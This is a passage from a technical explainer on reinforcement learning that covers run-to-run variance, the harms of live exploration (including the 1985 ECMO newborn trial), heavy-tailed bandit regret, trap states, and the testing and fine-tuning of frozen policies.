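Exploration ranks third by the standard deviation of final scores, but five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the exploration figure would run from about 10% to 48%. Nagarajan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the variances for exploration and for initial weights. Using the best tests instead of the final ones triples the figure for sampling from stored experience, because of a single unusually good network.

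Chance events also made the game much harder, which lowered the average score and inflated the standard deviation relative to it. In points, the standard deviation was 11 for chance events and 21 for exploration.

The rounding result shows how learning amplifies small differences. Graphics chips can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the last digits of the sum. The agents in this group took identical actions for tens of thousands of steps before a rounding difference changed a decision. After that, they gathered and learned from different experience, and their final scores had a relative standard deviation of 12%. Any source of randomness can start this process, so the figures in the table partly measure how sensitive the learning algorithm is to disturbances of any kind.

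The experiment also does not show what would happen without exploration, because every group explored. In the exploration group, only the choice of random actions differed from run to run. The identical runs also included random actions, the same ones at the same steps in every run. Their shared score still rose and fell sharply from one test to the next.

### Runs that fail early

For *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained agents to control simulated bodies from camera images, with 40 runs on each of five tasks. On a walking task, most runs ended with similar scores, but several failed early and never recovered. These failed runs accounted for most of the variance.

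Bjorck and colleagues tested whether bad luck at the start caused some runs to fail. They trained pairs of agents that shared the same random initial weights and the same first batch of experience from random actions, but had different random events afterwards. The scores within a pair showed almost no correlation, so neither the weights nor the initial exploration determined which runs failed. The test does not rule out an effect of later exploration, because that varied between the two agents along with everything else.

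They also tested whether the task was too unforgiving by replacing a growing share of trained walkers' actions with random ones. The score fell gradually, so the task is much more forgiving than cliff walking.

They traced one cause of the failures to the network. The agent squeezed each output *x* into the range from −1 to 1 with the function tanh(*x*), and the size of each correction depended on the slope of that function:

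$$\frac{d}{dx}\tanh(x)=1-\tanh^2(x)$$

At *x* = 0 the slope is 1, and at *x* = 5 it is about 0.0002. In the failed runs the outputs had grown so large that the actions stayed near their limits and the network hardly learned. The agent added its exploration noise after this step, so it kept exploring without learning from the results.

The most effective single change was to rescale the values in the network's last internal layer to a fixed length. Combined with two other changes, it cut the standard deviation on the walking task from 350 to 6 and raised the average score from 769 to 964. With two further changes, the average standard deviation over 21 tasks fell by more than two-thirds. None of these changes reduced the exploration noise. Unlucky exploration may still have contributed to some of the original failures, but most of the spread disappeared once the network could learn despite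 it.

The remedy does not work for every algorithm. When Tanaka and Mahmood tried the same rescaling and a related method, the spread between runs narrowed for PPO but generally stayed the same or widened for SAC.

### What happens without deliberate exploration

Schaul and colleagues compared two versions of an Atari agent. After an initial phase, the standard version chose 1% of its actions at random. The other version stopped exploring deliberately (ε = 0) after the first 2% of training, and it still learned well in many games.

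Schaul and colleagues attribute this to policy churn, the rapid change in the agent's top-rated actions during training. An agent that always takes its top-rated action still tries many different actions if its ratings keep changing. To remove this effect, they had some agents choose actions using an old copy of the network, which was replaced only about every 7,500 updates.

| | Acting on the latest network | Acting on an old copy |
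|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | Standard agent | Worse in some games |
| ε = 0 | Still learned well in many games | Performance often collapsed |

The comparison used only three agents per setting, so the results for individual games are uncertain. But it shows that an agent still tries new actions when ε is set to 0. Churn is not exploration in the strict sense, because the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value at that moment. It still produces varied experience, which was enough in many games.

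Schaul and colleagues think churn arises because updates are noisy and each update to a neural network can affect every situation at once. When they replaced part of the training with a simpler, linear model, churn dropped sharply. They estimate that a typical Atari agent changes its preferred action in each situation about a million times over a training run. A supervised program learning to read digits changed its answer for an average image only about ten times.

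Agents do not need that much churn to explore. In a further test, replacing the acting copy about every 1,000 updates preserved most of the benefit. Consistent with this, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) later found that a method for reducing churn improved learning across a range of tasks and algorithms.

### Swings caused by a single update

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured how much one update can change an agent's performance. They saved 600 policies while training simulated robots with PPO, SAC and TD3, another algorithm that learns from stored experience. They made 1,000 copies of each policy, gave each copy a single update based on different data, and measured its return. Every test started from the same position, with no randomness in the simulator or the agent's actions.

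Returns still varied widely. Rahn and colleagues counted how often an updated policy earned less than half of the most common return *Y*:

$$\mathrm{LTP}=P\left[0\le Y<\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{mode}(Y)\right]$$

For many policies, up to roughly 10% of updates made a walking robot fail. The failing robots earned rewards at the same rate as the successful ones until a sudden misstep, after which they fell or got stuck. Two policies with the same average return could differ greatly in how often an update made them fail.

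Random actions during the tests cannot explain these failures, but exploration may have contributed to the updates. Each PPO update used fresh data from a policy with random variations. The SAC and TD3 updates differed only in the sample each drew from the same store of experience. Jabs and colleagues have since proposed a training method to steer agents away from such fragile policies. It estimates the whole distribution of future returns, not just the average, and uses its shape in each update.

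In *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?*, Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2025) removed exploration from the learning process. Their agent learned to balance a pole on a moving cart from 20,000 recorded steps of random actions. This data stayed fixed during learning, so new exploration could not cause any swings in performance.

Wissmann and colleagues removed two common sources of error by replacing the agent's estimates of future reward with values computed from the exact equations of the cart and pole. Performance still swung severely. Over 100 rounds of learning, on average only 28% of the resulting policies could balance the pole reliably. In one case, the policy from round 18 succeeded from every starting position, and the policy from round 19 failed completely.

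Wissmann and colleagues then retrained the network in each round from 100 different sets of initial weights, using identical target values. Performance still varied widely within almost every round. They attribute this to jumps in the true values between almost identical pole angles. A neural network smooths over these jumps, so it overrates some actions and underrates others, and a few wrong pushes in a row let the pole fall. When they added 5% random actions to the calculation of the values, the jumps became smaller but did not disappear.

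### Noise that exploration adds to updates

Exploration can still make updates less reliable. REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms that adjust a policy directly, tries random variations of an action and makes those that earned more reward more likely. Each update is an estimate of the direction in which the policy should change. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, compared the variance of that estimate *ĝ* with the square of the true gradient *g*, which gives the right direction and size:

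$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

They found that the ratio typically rises as the policy approaches an optimum. In some cases it grows without limit, which can make training unstable and cause the policy to collapse.

A simple example shows why. Suppose an agent has to choose a number as close as possible to a target, and its reward is minus the squared distance. It picks its number from a bell curve whose centre is a distance *d* from the target and whose width is σ. For a single try, the ratio works out as

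$$\frac{d^2}{4\sigma^2}+3.5+\frac{15\sigma^2}{4d^2}$$

With σ = 1, the ratio is 5.4 at a distance of 2, 7.5 at a distance of 1, and 379 at a distance of 0.1. Averaging over several tries divides the ratio by the number of tries, so at a distance of 0.1 the agent needs about 379 tries to reduce the noise to the level of the signal. The rewards in this example are deterministic, so all the noise comes from exploration.

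Reducing exploration helps only up to a point. At a distance of 0.1, reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 lowers the ratio from 379 to 7.5. Reducing σ further to 0.01 raises the ratio to about 29, because the agent's tries have become too similar to show which direction is better.

### What share belongs to exploration

Researchers can measure how much exploratory actions directly lower an agent's score by testing the same agent with exploration on and off, as in the cliff-walking example. Nagarajan, Rahn and their colleagues turned exploration off during scoring, so exploratory actions did not directly lower the scores in their tests.

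The effect on what an agent learns is much harder to isolate. Nagarajan and colleagues' experiment suggests that exploration accounts for roughly 15% of the combined variance between runs from four sources, which are exploration, initial weights, stored samples and rounding. This estimate covers one algorithm and one game, with five runs per source. It leaves out chance events because the agents tested with them played a harder version of the game.

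Adding up the effects of the sources also assumes that each contributes independently, which is probably wrong. If rounding alone can make two runs drift apart, a second source of randomness may add little to the drift. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), which covers deep learning in general, cites research showing that the effects of different sources do not simply add up. It also cites a study in which all the sources had similar effects on the results.

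Exploration contributes to large swings but is not their only cause. Different exploratory actions alone were enough to make Nagarajan and colleagues' agents end with different scores, but Wissmann and colleagues' agent went from success to failure without any new exploration. No study discussed here supports a precise estimate of exploration's share, and Tanaka and Mahmood's ranges of 12% to 29% combine all the causes.

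More runs would make the estimates more precise, but they would not produce one figure for all agents, because the share of the spread that exploration causes depends on the algorithm and on what else varies. Bjorck and colleagues showed that the algorithm matters when they removed most of the spread without reducing exploration. Nagarajan and colleagues gave all the agents in their chance-events group the same random actions at the same steps, but the agents were soon in different situations, where the same random move to the left can save the ball for one agent and lose it for another.

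## What harm can exploration do, and why do good averages hide it?

An agent that falls off the cliff in the grid example loses 100 points and can start again. When an agent learns in live use, how serious the harm is depends on whether anyone can undo it and on who suffers it.

A recoverable loss lowers performance until the agent or its operators correct the mistake. A state the agent cannot leave, often called a trap, rules out good results from then on. Exploration can also harm the people present while the agent learns. These harms can overlap. For example, a death is permanent for the patient, but an agent that treats one patient after another begins its next episode.

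The newborn trial in this table is a documented case, and the other eleven entries are hypothetical.

| | Recoverable loss | State the agent cannot leave | Cost to the people present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A trial dose causes a day of nausea | A trial dose destroys a patient's kidneys | A newborn gets the less effective treatment by chance (documented, 1985) |
| Driving | A car tries a slow route and arrives late | A car tries a late braking point and crashes | Pedestrians near the first cars bear the risk, and later road users benefit |
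| Power supply | A generator setting wastes fuel for an hour | An overload wrecks equipment the controller needs | One district loses power during a test |
| Trading | A small loss that later trades make up | A loss uses up the fund's capital, so it has to stop trading | The first clients pay for the mistakes |

The same average loss can hide very different harms. Suppose three agents each treat 1,000 patients and lose an average of 1 point per patient compared with the best treatment. Agent A loses 1 point with every patient, agent B loses 1,000 points with a single patient, and agent C loses 50 points with each of its first 20 patients. The conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average loss over the worst 1% of patients, is 1 point for A, 100 for B and 50 for C. But CVaR doesn't show that all of agent C's losses fell on its earliest patients.

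### A scheduler that flooded its own queues

Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, measured what happens when an agent learns while it runs a computer system. They simulated a service with ten servers and fed it records of real requests to a large web company. One job in ten took ten times as long as normal and held up the jobs behind it. To avoid these delays, the service could send a copy of a late job to another server and use whichever result came back first.

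Twice a second, the agent either set how long the service should wait before copying a job, from 3 to 300 milliseconds, or turned copying off. Latency is the time from a job's arrival to its completion, and the agent's reward depended on the latency that 95% of jobs stayed within. A shorter wait helps more late jobs but gives the servers more work.

Without safeguards, this latency sometimes rose during exploration to ten times the worst level with safeguards. In occasional runs the agent never learned, and the queues grew beyond tens of thousands of jobs.

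Hamadanian and colleagues attribute these failures to a vicious circle. Once the queues were long enough, every job took more than 300 milliseconds, so the service copied every job no matter which waiting time the agent chose. Only turning copying off could shorten the queues. While the agent was trying to learn this, the queues kept growing, so it kept facing new situations and never spent long enough in any of them to learn what to do.

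This can happen within minutes. Suppose the servers can process 1,000 jobs a second and 600 arrive each second. If the servers have to process two copies of each job, the backlog grows by 200 a second and reaches 60,000 after five minutes. With copying off, it would shrink by 400 a second and disappear in two and a half minutes. An operator who knows to turn copying off can therefore recover from the overload, but the agents that never learned to do this stayed stuck in it.

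The researchers' fallback turned copying off whenever a queue passed 50 jobs and gave control back to the agent once every queue was below 3. With this rule, latency stayed within bounds throughout training. The comparison does not show how much of the harm came from deliberate exploration and how much from faulty updates, because the fallback limits the damage from both.

The agent needed about 730,000 decisions to learn one pattern of requests, which would take roughly four days at two decisions a second. Training in advance was not a good substitute, because agents trained on requests to one service did worse on requests to another.

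The same researchers also simulated a video service in which the agent chose the picture quality. Early in training, its choices stalled playback for as long as the video lasted. By the end, the stalls totalled a few seconds. In real use, the first viewers would have sat through the long stalls while the agent learned.

To protect those viewers, the researchers let a simple rule take over whenever little downloaded video remained. The rule alone would have kept the agent from learning to handle such moments, so they often understated the amount of remaining video in the agent's input, which let it practise while playback was safe. Playback stalled far less during training, and the agent performed just as well at the end.

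### The 1985 newborn trial

*Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) describes a University of Michigan trial of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in newborns whose lungs were failing. In ECMO, a heart-lung machine pumps blood through an artificial lung outside the body. The doctors admitted babies they judged to have at least an 80% risk of death under conventional treatment. They did not want to withhold ECMO from half the patients, because 28 of 40 dying babies of similar weight had survived on it in earlier use.

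They used a simple learning rule called randomized play-the-winner, which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment. For each baby, the statistician draws a ball, assigns that treatment and puts the ball back. If a baby survives on ECMO or dies on conventional treatment, the statistician adds an ECMO ball. If a baby dies on ECMO or survives on conventional treatment, the statistician adds a conventional ball. Once the statistician has added ten balls of one type, the draws stop and all later patients get that treatment.

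The first baby drew ECMO and survived. The second drew conventional treatment, which had a one-in-three chance, and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball, and every later baby in the trial received ECMO.

All 11 babies on ECMO survived to leave hospital, and the only baby on conventional treatment died. Bartlett and colleagues expected survival rates of 90% with ECMO and 10% with conventional treatment. At those rates, an even split would have saved half the babies on average. In the trial, 11 of the 12 babies survived, or 92%. The baby who died entered the trial at five days old and died at 13 days old.

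One control patient is very weak evidence. If the two treatments were equally good and one of the 12 babies died, the chance that it was the single control would be one in 12, or about 8%. Even if conventional treatment saved 90% of such babies, a single control patient would have a 10% chance of dying.

Bartlett and colleagues argued that other evidence filled the gap. Before their unit had ECMO, more than 90% of babies who met the criteria had died. Ten more babies met the criteria after the trial. The eight who received ECMO survived, and the two who went without it died. Among all the babies counted as meeting the criteria, 19 of 19 survived with ECMO and none of five survived without it. From the 19 survivors, the researchers calculated with 99% confidence that ECMO saved at least 78.5% of such babies.

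But only one of the five babies who went without ECMO had been randomly assigned to do so. The doctors had excluded two of the others from the randomization because they considered the babies' conditions incompatible with a normal life. The argument therefore depends on past death rates, which may not apply to new patients.

According to *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease*, the trial drew heavy criticism, and Pearl O'Rourke ran a larger one in Boston in 1989 as a result. There, six of ten babies survived on conventional treatment, far more than the 10% that the Michigan doctors had assumed. The hospital and the patients were different, so this does not prove the Michigan figure wrong, but it shows how risky it was to rely on one. Later evidence still favoured ECMO:

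| | Survived with ECMO | Survived with conventional treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | 11 of 11 | 0 of 1 |
| Boston, 1989 | 28 of 29 | 6 of 10 |
| Review of four studies | 77% | 44% |

The Michigan doctors had therefore probably backed the better treatment, but their trial did not settle the matter. Eleven years later, the *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) still called the value of ECMO for mature newborns controversial, because doctors interpreted the evidence differently.

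Bartlett and colleagues wrote that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. Suppose that every baby on ECMO survives and every control dies. With one pair of balls, an average of two of the first ten babies get conventional treatment, and there is a 36% chance that at most one does. With three pairs, the average is 3.1 and the chance falls to 13%. On these assumptions, the stronger evidence from three pairs means about one more death on average than with one pair, and an even split would mean three more than with one pair. A commentary on the trial, *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation and the Play the Winner Rule*, noted that some observers also had ethical doubts about conventional randomized trials.

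The doctors asked for consent only after the draw, and only from the parents of babies assigned to ECMO, because they held that conventional treatment did not require it. *Pediatric ECMO Research* reports that both this trial and the Boston one led to controversy over consent and how patients were assigned.

The rule also learned from a short-term result, so it counted all 11 ECMO babies as successes even though three of them died after leaving hospital. One of the three, who died at 18 months, had suffered a brain haemorrhage during the treatment.

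### Why the lowest average regret has a heavy tail

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among the same options, like the two-option example. Designers usually judge a bandit algorithm by its expected regret, the average over many possible runs. In 1985, Lai and Robbins proved how low it can go. For two options whose rewards follow bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂, where μ₁ is the higher, a good algorithm has to try the worse option about this many times in *T* steps:

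$$\frac{\ln T}{d(\mu_2,\mu_1)},\qquad\text{where } d(x,y)=\frac{(x-y)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and *d* measures how easily one can tell from samples that an option with mean *x* does not have mean *y*. With means of 0.1 and 0 and σ = 1, the limit is about 1,840 tries in 10,000 steps, or a regret of 184 points.

Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied algorithms that reach this limit, including Thompson sampling and a version of UCB. They proved that the regret *R* of a single run then has a heavy tail:

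$$P(R>x)\approx\frac{1}{x}$$

This approximation holds for large regrets, up to a fixed fraction of *T*. It ignores constant factors, so it shows how fast the probability falls but not its exact value. A regret ten times as large is about a tenth as likely. Very large regrets would be far rarer if regret followed a bell curve.

The argument goes as follows:

1. The better option starts with a few bad rewards, so its average looks like *m*, which is below μ₂.
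2. The algorithm now tries it as rarely as it would try a bad option, about ln *T* / *d*(*m*, μ₂) times in *T* steps.
3. The mistake lasts if those few tries also turn out badly. The probability that *n* rewards average only *m* is about *e* to the power −*n* × *d*(*m*, μ₁).
4. Putting the number of tries from step 2 in place of *n* gives

$$P\approx T^{-d(m,\mu_1)/d(m,\mu_2)}$$

The worse the start, the fewer further bad rewards the mistake needs. With the same two options and 10,000 steps, the figures are:

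| Average the better option appears to have | Tries it gets | Power of 1/*T* |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1,842 | 4 |
| −1 | 18 | 1.21 |
| −2 | 5 | 1.10 |

As the start gets worse, the power approaches 1, and the probability of choosing the worse option for almost the whole run approaches 1/*T*. The opposite mistake, overrating the worse option, is much less likely to last. The algorithm would keep choosing that option, so sustaining the mistake would take thousands of lucky rewards in a row instead of a few unlucky ones.

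Rare, severe failures barely change the average. A failure with probability 1/*T* and a regret of about *T* adds only about 1 point to the expected regret. Suppose that a typical run of 1,000 steps has a regret of 20, but one run in 1,000 has a regret of 1,000. The expected regret is about 21, but someone who can run the trial only once faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of a regret almost 50 times as large.

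The proof assumes that the rewards are independent, that they come from a family of distributions known to the designers, and that the algorithm reaches the Lai–Robbins limit on every problem in that family. The exact 1/*x* tail also requires rewards of a suitable kind, such as those that follow a bell curve. When each result is simply a success or a failure, the tail is lighter. For one such algorithm, Fan and Glynn found that the probability falls as 1/*x* to the power

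$$\frac{\ln(1-\mu_1)}{\ln(1-\mu_2)}$$

With success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the power is 1.32, so the tail is still heavy. With the survival rates of 0.9 and 0.1 that the Michigan doctors expected, the power is about 22, and a lasting mistake is extremely unlikely. The tail is heaviest when the options are close, which is also when each wrong choice does the least harm.

The tail can be even heavier if the designers' assumptions are wrong. When the variance of bell-curve rewards is twice what the algorithm assumes, the probability that regret exceeds *x* falls only as 1/√*x*, and expected regret grows at least roughly as fast as √*T*. Rewards that depend on earlier rewards have a similar effect.

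Exploring more makes very large regrets less likely. Fan and Glynn multiplied the amount of exploration in the UCB algorithm by 1 + *b* and proved that the chance of a regret above *x* then falls at least as fast as (1/*x*) to the power 1 + *b*. The expected regret rises by the same factor as the exploration. Doubling exploration would double the expected regret, but on this rough scale the chance of a regret above 1,000 would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. In simulations of 7,000 steps with up to 75% more exploration, the chances of large regrets matched the theory.

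*A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (2022) names finance, healthcare and supply chains as fields where such tails matter. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, worked out how much average performance designers must give up for a lighter tail. If they accept an expected regret of order √*T* on each problem, the chance of a much larger regret *x* can fall as fast as

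$$e^{-\sqrt{T}}\ \text{ if the designers know } T,\qquad e^{-\sqrt{x}}\ \text{ if they do not}$$

Both formulas leave out constants and slowly growing factors. For 10,000 steps, √*T* is 100, while ln *T* is only about 9, so average performance is considerably worse. In return, the exponent for a regret of 400 is −100 if the designers know *T* and −20 if they do not. They know *T* in a trial with a fixed number of patients, but not in a web service that runs indefinitely.

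In *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, Panda and Agrawal (2026) extended the results to much broader families of rewards. For rewards with finitely many possible values, such as a symptom score from 0 to 10, they proved exactly how fast the tail of one optimized algorithm's regret distribution falls. They note that very large regret in a clinical trial can mean many patients received the worse treatment.

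### Why an agent that must learn everything enters a trap

A bandit agent that has misjudged an option can always go back to it. Much of reinforcement learning theory similarly assumes ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied what happens when this assumption doesn't hold.

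Their agent acts for ever, without restarts. Its value *V* is the reward it can expect from now on, on a scale from 0 to 1, with later rewards counting less. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it is:

$$V^*(h_t)-V^{\pi}(h_t)\to 0$$

Here *h*ₜ is everything that happened before step *t*, *V*\* is the value of the best possible policy and *V* with the superscript π is the value of the agent's own policy. This must hold with probability 1 in every computable environment, meaning every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. The standard is lenient in that an agent in a trap meets it, because no policy could do better from there. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) had already proved that agents meeting this standard can exist, provided they look only a limited distance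 ahead.

The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings almost the maximum reward for ever. Suppose that a trap exists and that the agent keeps getting recognizable opportunities to enter it. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Take any sequence of actions, such as steering off a bridge, and suppose that the agent tries it a few times and then never again.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the next try, which would bring the maximum reward for ever.
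3. The agent never makes that try, so it has the same experience and behaves the same way in both worlds. In the second world, it keeps passing up the maximum reward, so it is not optimal there.
4. The guarantee covers the second world too, so this is a contradiction. The agent must therefore try the sequence again and again, without end.
5. If each try has a probability of at least ε of ending in the trap, the chance of escaping *n* times is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero.

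More exactly, with probability 1, the agent either enters the trap or stops getting opportunities to do so. If the trap is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call an agent without such opportunities incapacitated, because a real-world agent would have to lose many of its abilities before it could no longer destroy itself. The theorem does not bound how long this takes. A weaker version covers agents that are optimal only on average over time, including one that uses Thompson sampling.

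The theorem does not apply to simple epsilon-greedy agents because they lack this guarantee, but this does not make them safe. If ε stays constant and a short series of wrong actions leads to a trap, random actions will eventually produce that series.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that give up the guarantee. An agent with prior knowledge can decide that the second world is too unlikely to be worth testing. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent with a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an uncertain one that gives nothing at first but may start to give 1 at some unknown step. The agent initially assigns a 50% probability to this never happening. Trying the uncertain action once at the start has an expected value of 0.59, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability it assigns to the action never giving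 a reward rises to 99%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring.

The agent will stop even if the action would have brought good rewards from step 101 onward. Its safety also depends on its initial beliefs, since an agent that starts out too optimistic about a dangerous action may try it before learning that it is dangerous.

Another option is to let someone else explore. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor, such as a human expert, more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. They proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. The proof assumes that the agent looks only a limited distance ahead and that the mentor's way of acting is among the possibilities the agent considers.

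Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee scored higher than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to its mentor in about 7% of steps.

A stronger result is possible when the agent can fully observe a world with a finite number of states. Cohen and colleagues cite work by Kosoy in which the agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen its mentor take that action there. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total regret stays finite.

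Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and the agent can still enter a trap when it takes the action it believes is best. Cohen and colleagues prefer a mentor who blocks dangerous actions as they come up, if the mentor can recognize them. They warn that in a complex environment, a mentor may never take some dangerous series of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not see the danger when the agent begins it.

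## What changes when learning stops, and what happens if it restarts?

Operators can avoid live exploration by training the agent in a simulator or on recorded data, then freezing its policy before use. This ends the swings in performance from one update to the next, but chance events in the environment still affect the results, and the agent can no longer correct its mistakes.

### What freezing removes and what it leaves

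A frozen policy can still act randomly if it draws its actions from the probabilities it has learned. To remove this randomness, operators also have to make the policy always take its top choice, which stopped the falls in cliff walking.

| | Policy keeps updating | Frozen policy |
|---|---|---|
| Samples its actions | Random actions, and changes between updates | Random actions at fixed rates |
| Always takes the top choice | Changes between updates | The same action whenever the same situation occurs |

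Suppose a frozen policy controls a valve and gives a harmful setting a probability of 1% in a routine situation. Over 10,000 such decisions, an agent that samples from the policy will choose the harmful setting about 100 times, while one that always takes the most probable setting will never choose it. In a rare situation that was misjudged during training, the harmful setting might have a probability of 60%. The sampling agent would then choose it 60% of the time and the other agent would choose it every time, so test results for one do not apply to the other.

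Engineers can find and reproduce an error more easily if it happens the same way every time, but every copy of the policy shares that error. If 1,000 machines run the same frozen policy and a cold spell puts them all in a situation the policy misjudges, they can all fail on the same day.

A frozen policy also cannot adapt. If the commuter had frozen her choice of route before a road closed, she would keep driving to the closed road every morning.

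### Why testing suits a frozen policy

Every trial of a frozen policy tests the same policy, so testers can add up the results of as many trials as they like. If the policy fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

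The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

If one failure occurs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, and testers need about 4,700 trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, so 3,000 trials in a simulator only put a bound on the failure rate in the simulator.

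At 100 episodes a week, a frozen policy needs 30 weeks to complete 3,000 episodes. If the policy changes every week, each version completes only 100, which is too few to show that its failure rate is below about 3%, even if it never fails. Thirty weeks without a failure would still show that the average failure rate of the 30 versions was probably below 1 in 1,000. But if 29 versions were perfect and one failed 3% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in those 30 weeks.

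Testers also can't use one version's record to bound how the next will behave, because successive versions may behave differently. Rahn and colleagues found that a single update can make a walking robot fall.

### Choosing which version to freeze

Training usually produces many checkpoints, which are saved versions of the policy, and designers tend to freeze the one with the best test score. That score is probably too high. Suppose that 20 checkpoints are equally good, with a true average return of 500, and that chance gives their test scores a standard deviation of 10. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected top score is

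$$500+1.87\times10\approx519$$

The winner's score overstates its true performance by about 19 points. The error would be about 12 points with 5 checkpoints and about 25 with 100. Testing each checkpoint on four times as many episodes halves the standard deviation and therefore the error. Designers can also retest the winner on new episodes and report only the second score, which doesn't have this bias.

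Testing several versions and picking the one with the fewest failures can make a safety test misleading. If 20 versions each fail 3% of the time and testers run 100 episodes with each, there is a 62% chance that at least one version has no failures. Testers who applied the 3/*n* rule to that version would conclude that it fails less than 3% of the time, although it is no better than the others. They avoid this error by choosing a version first and then counting its failures in new trials.

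### Why performance falls when learning restarts

Operators may want to restart learning because conditions have changed or because the frozen policy was never very good. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the quality of the recorded data limits what an agent can learn offline. A common plan is therefore to train a policy on stored data and then improve it through online learning, which is called fine-tuning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy that collects new data has to meet the same safety requirements as any other online control system, however carefully it was trained offline.

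*Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) gives the example of a hospital's heating and cooling system. The recorded data show the behavior of the present controls, which keep people comfortable but probably waste energy. An agent could learn to save energy, but the hospital could not let patients get too cold while the agent learned.

Such a period is likely. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned near-optimal policies for simulated robots with several algorithms, including some designed to protect the original policy. With every algorithm, performance dropped in at least one of two tasks. In a further test on three tasks, policies that started out better had larger drops, partly because in two of the tasks all the agents fell to almost the level of random behaviour.

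One explanation starts with offline learning, in which an agent can't find out that it has overrated an action missing from the record. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used offline method, adds a penalty to the usual prediction error:

$$\text{loss}=\text{prediction error}+\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\right)$$

The first average covers actions the current policy π would take, and the second covers actions in the data *D*. Training reduces the loss, so it lowers the value estimates of actions the policy favours unless *D* supports them. The number α sets the strength of the penalty.

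In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found that this penalty can push the estimates far below the true values. Suppose the policy's usual action returns 50, but the agent estimates 10. Exploring online, the agent tries an action that returns 20. This looks better than 10, so the agent switches to it, and its return falls from 50 to 20. In their experiments, performance recovered while the estimates rose to a realistic scale.

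The opposite error can also cause a drop. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that selects the best action in its starting state but has an arbitrary, much too high value estimate for a state missing from the data. The agent does well until an exploratory action takes it into that state. It then uses the false estimate to update the value of the exploratory action, and prefers that action for many more episodes before correcting the mistake. Exploration triggers the drop in both accounts, but it does lasting damage only because the value estimates are wrong.

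A third explanation, which does not depend on exploratory actions, is that fine-tuning passes through a region of low reward between two networks that perform well. *SMAC* (de Lara and Shkurti, 2026) tested blends of the weights from before and after fine-tuning, mixed in varying proportions. In tasks where performance had dropped during fine-tuning, the blends scored worse than the original network. Larger datasets did not remove the drop. The blends lie on a straight line between the two networks, which real training does not follow, so their low scores are evidence for this explanation but not proof.

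### Cal-QL and warm-start learning

Nakamoto and colleagues' remedy, calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), stops the penalty from pushing an estimate below the return of a reference policy, usually the one that produced the data. It replaces *Q* in the first average with

$$\max\left(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\right)$$

where *V* with the superscript μ is the reference policy's average return from that state. If the recorded behaviour returned 30 in the example above, the estimate for the usual action would stay at about 30, and the action that returns 20 would no longer look better. An action that returns 35 still would, so the method limits the drop without ruling it out. Cal-QL outperformed earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks.

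Nakamoto and colleagues kept the stored data and mixed it into the online training. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when designers discard that data, perhaps because there is too much of it to keep training on. In a simulated kitchen task, the success rate of agents trained with CQL fell almost to zero and never recovered. The success rate of Cal-QL agents also fell, but recovered to about its original level.

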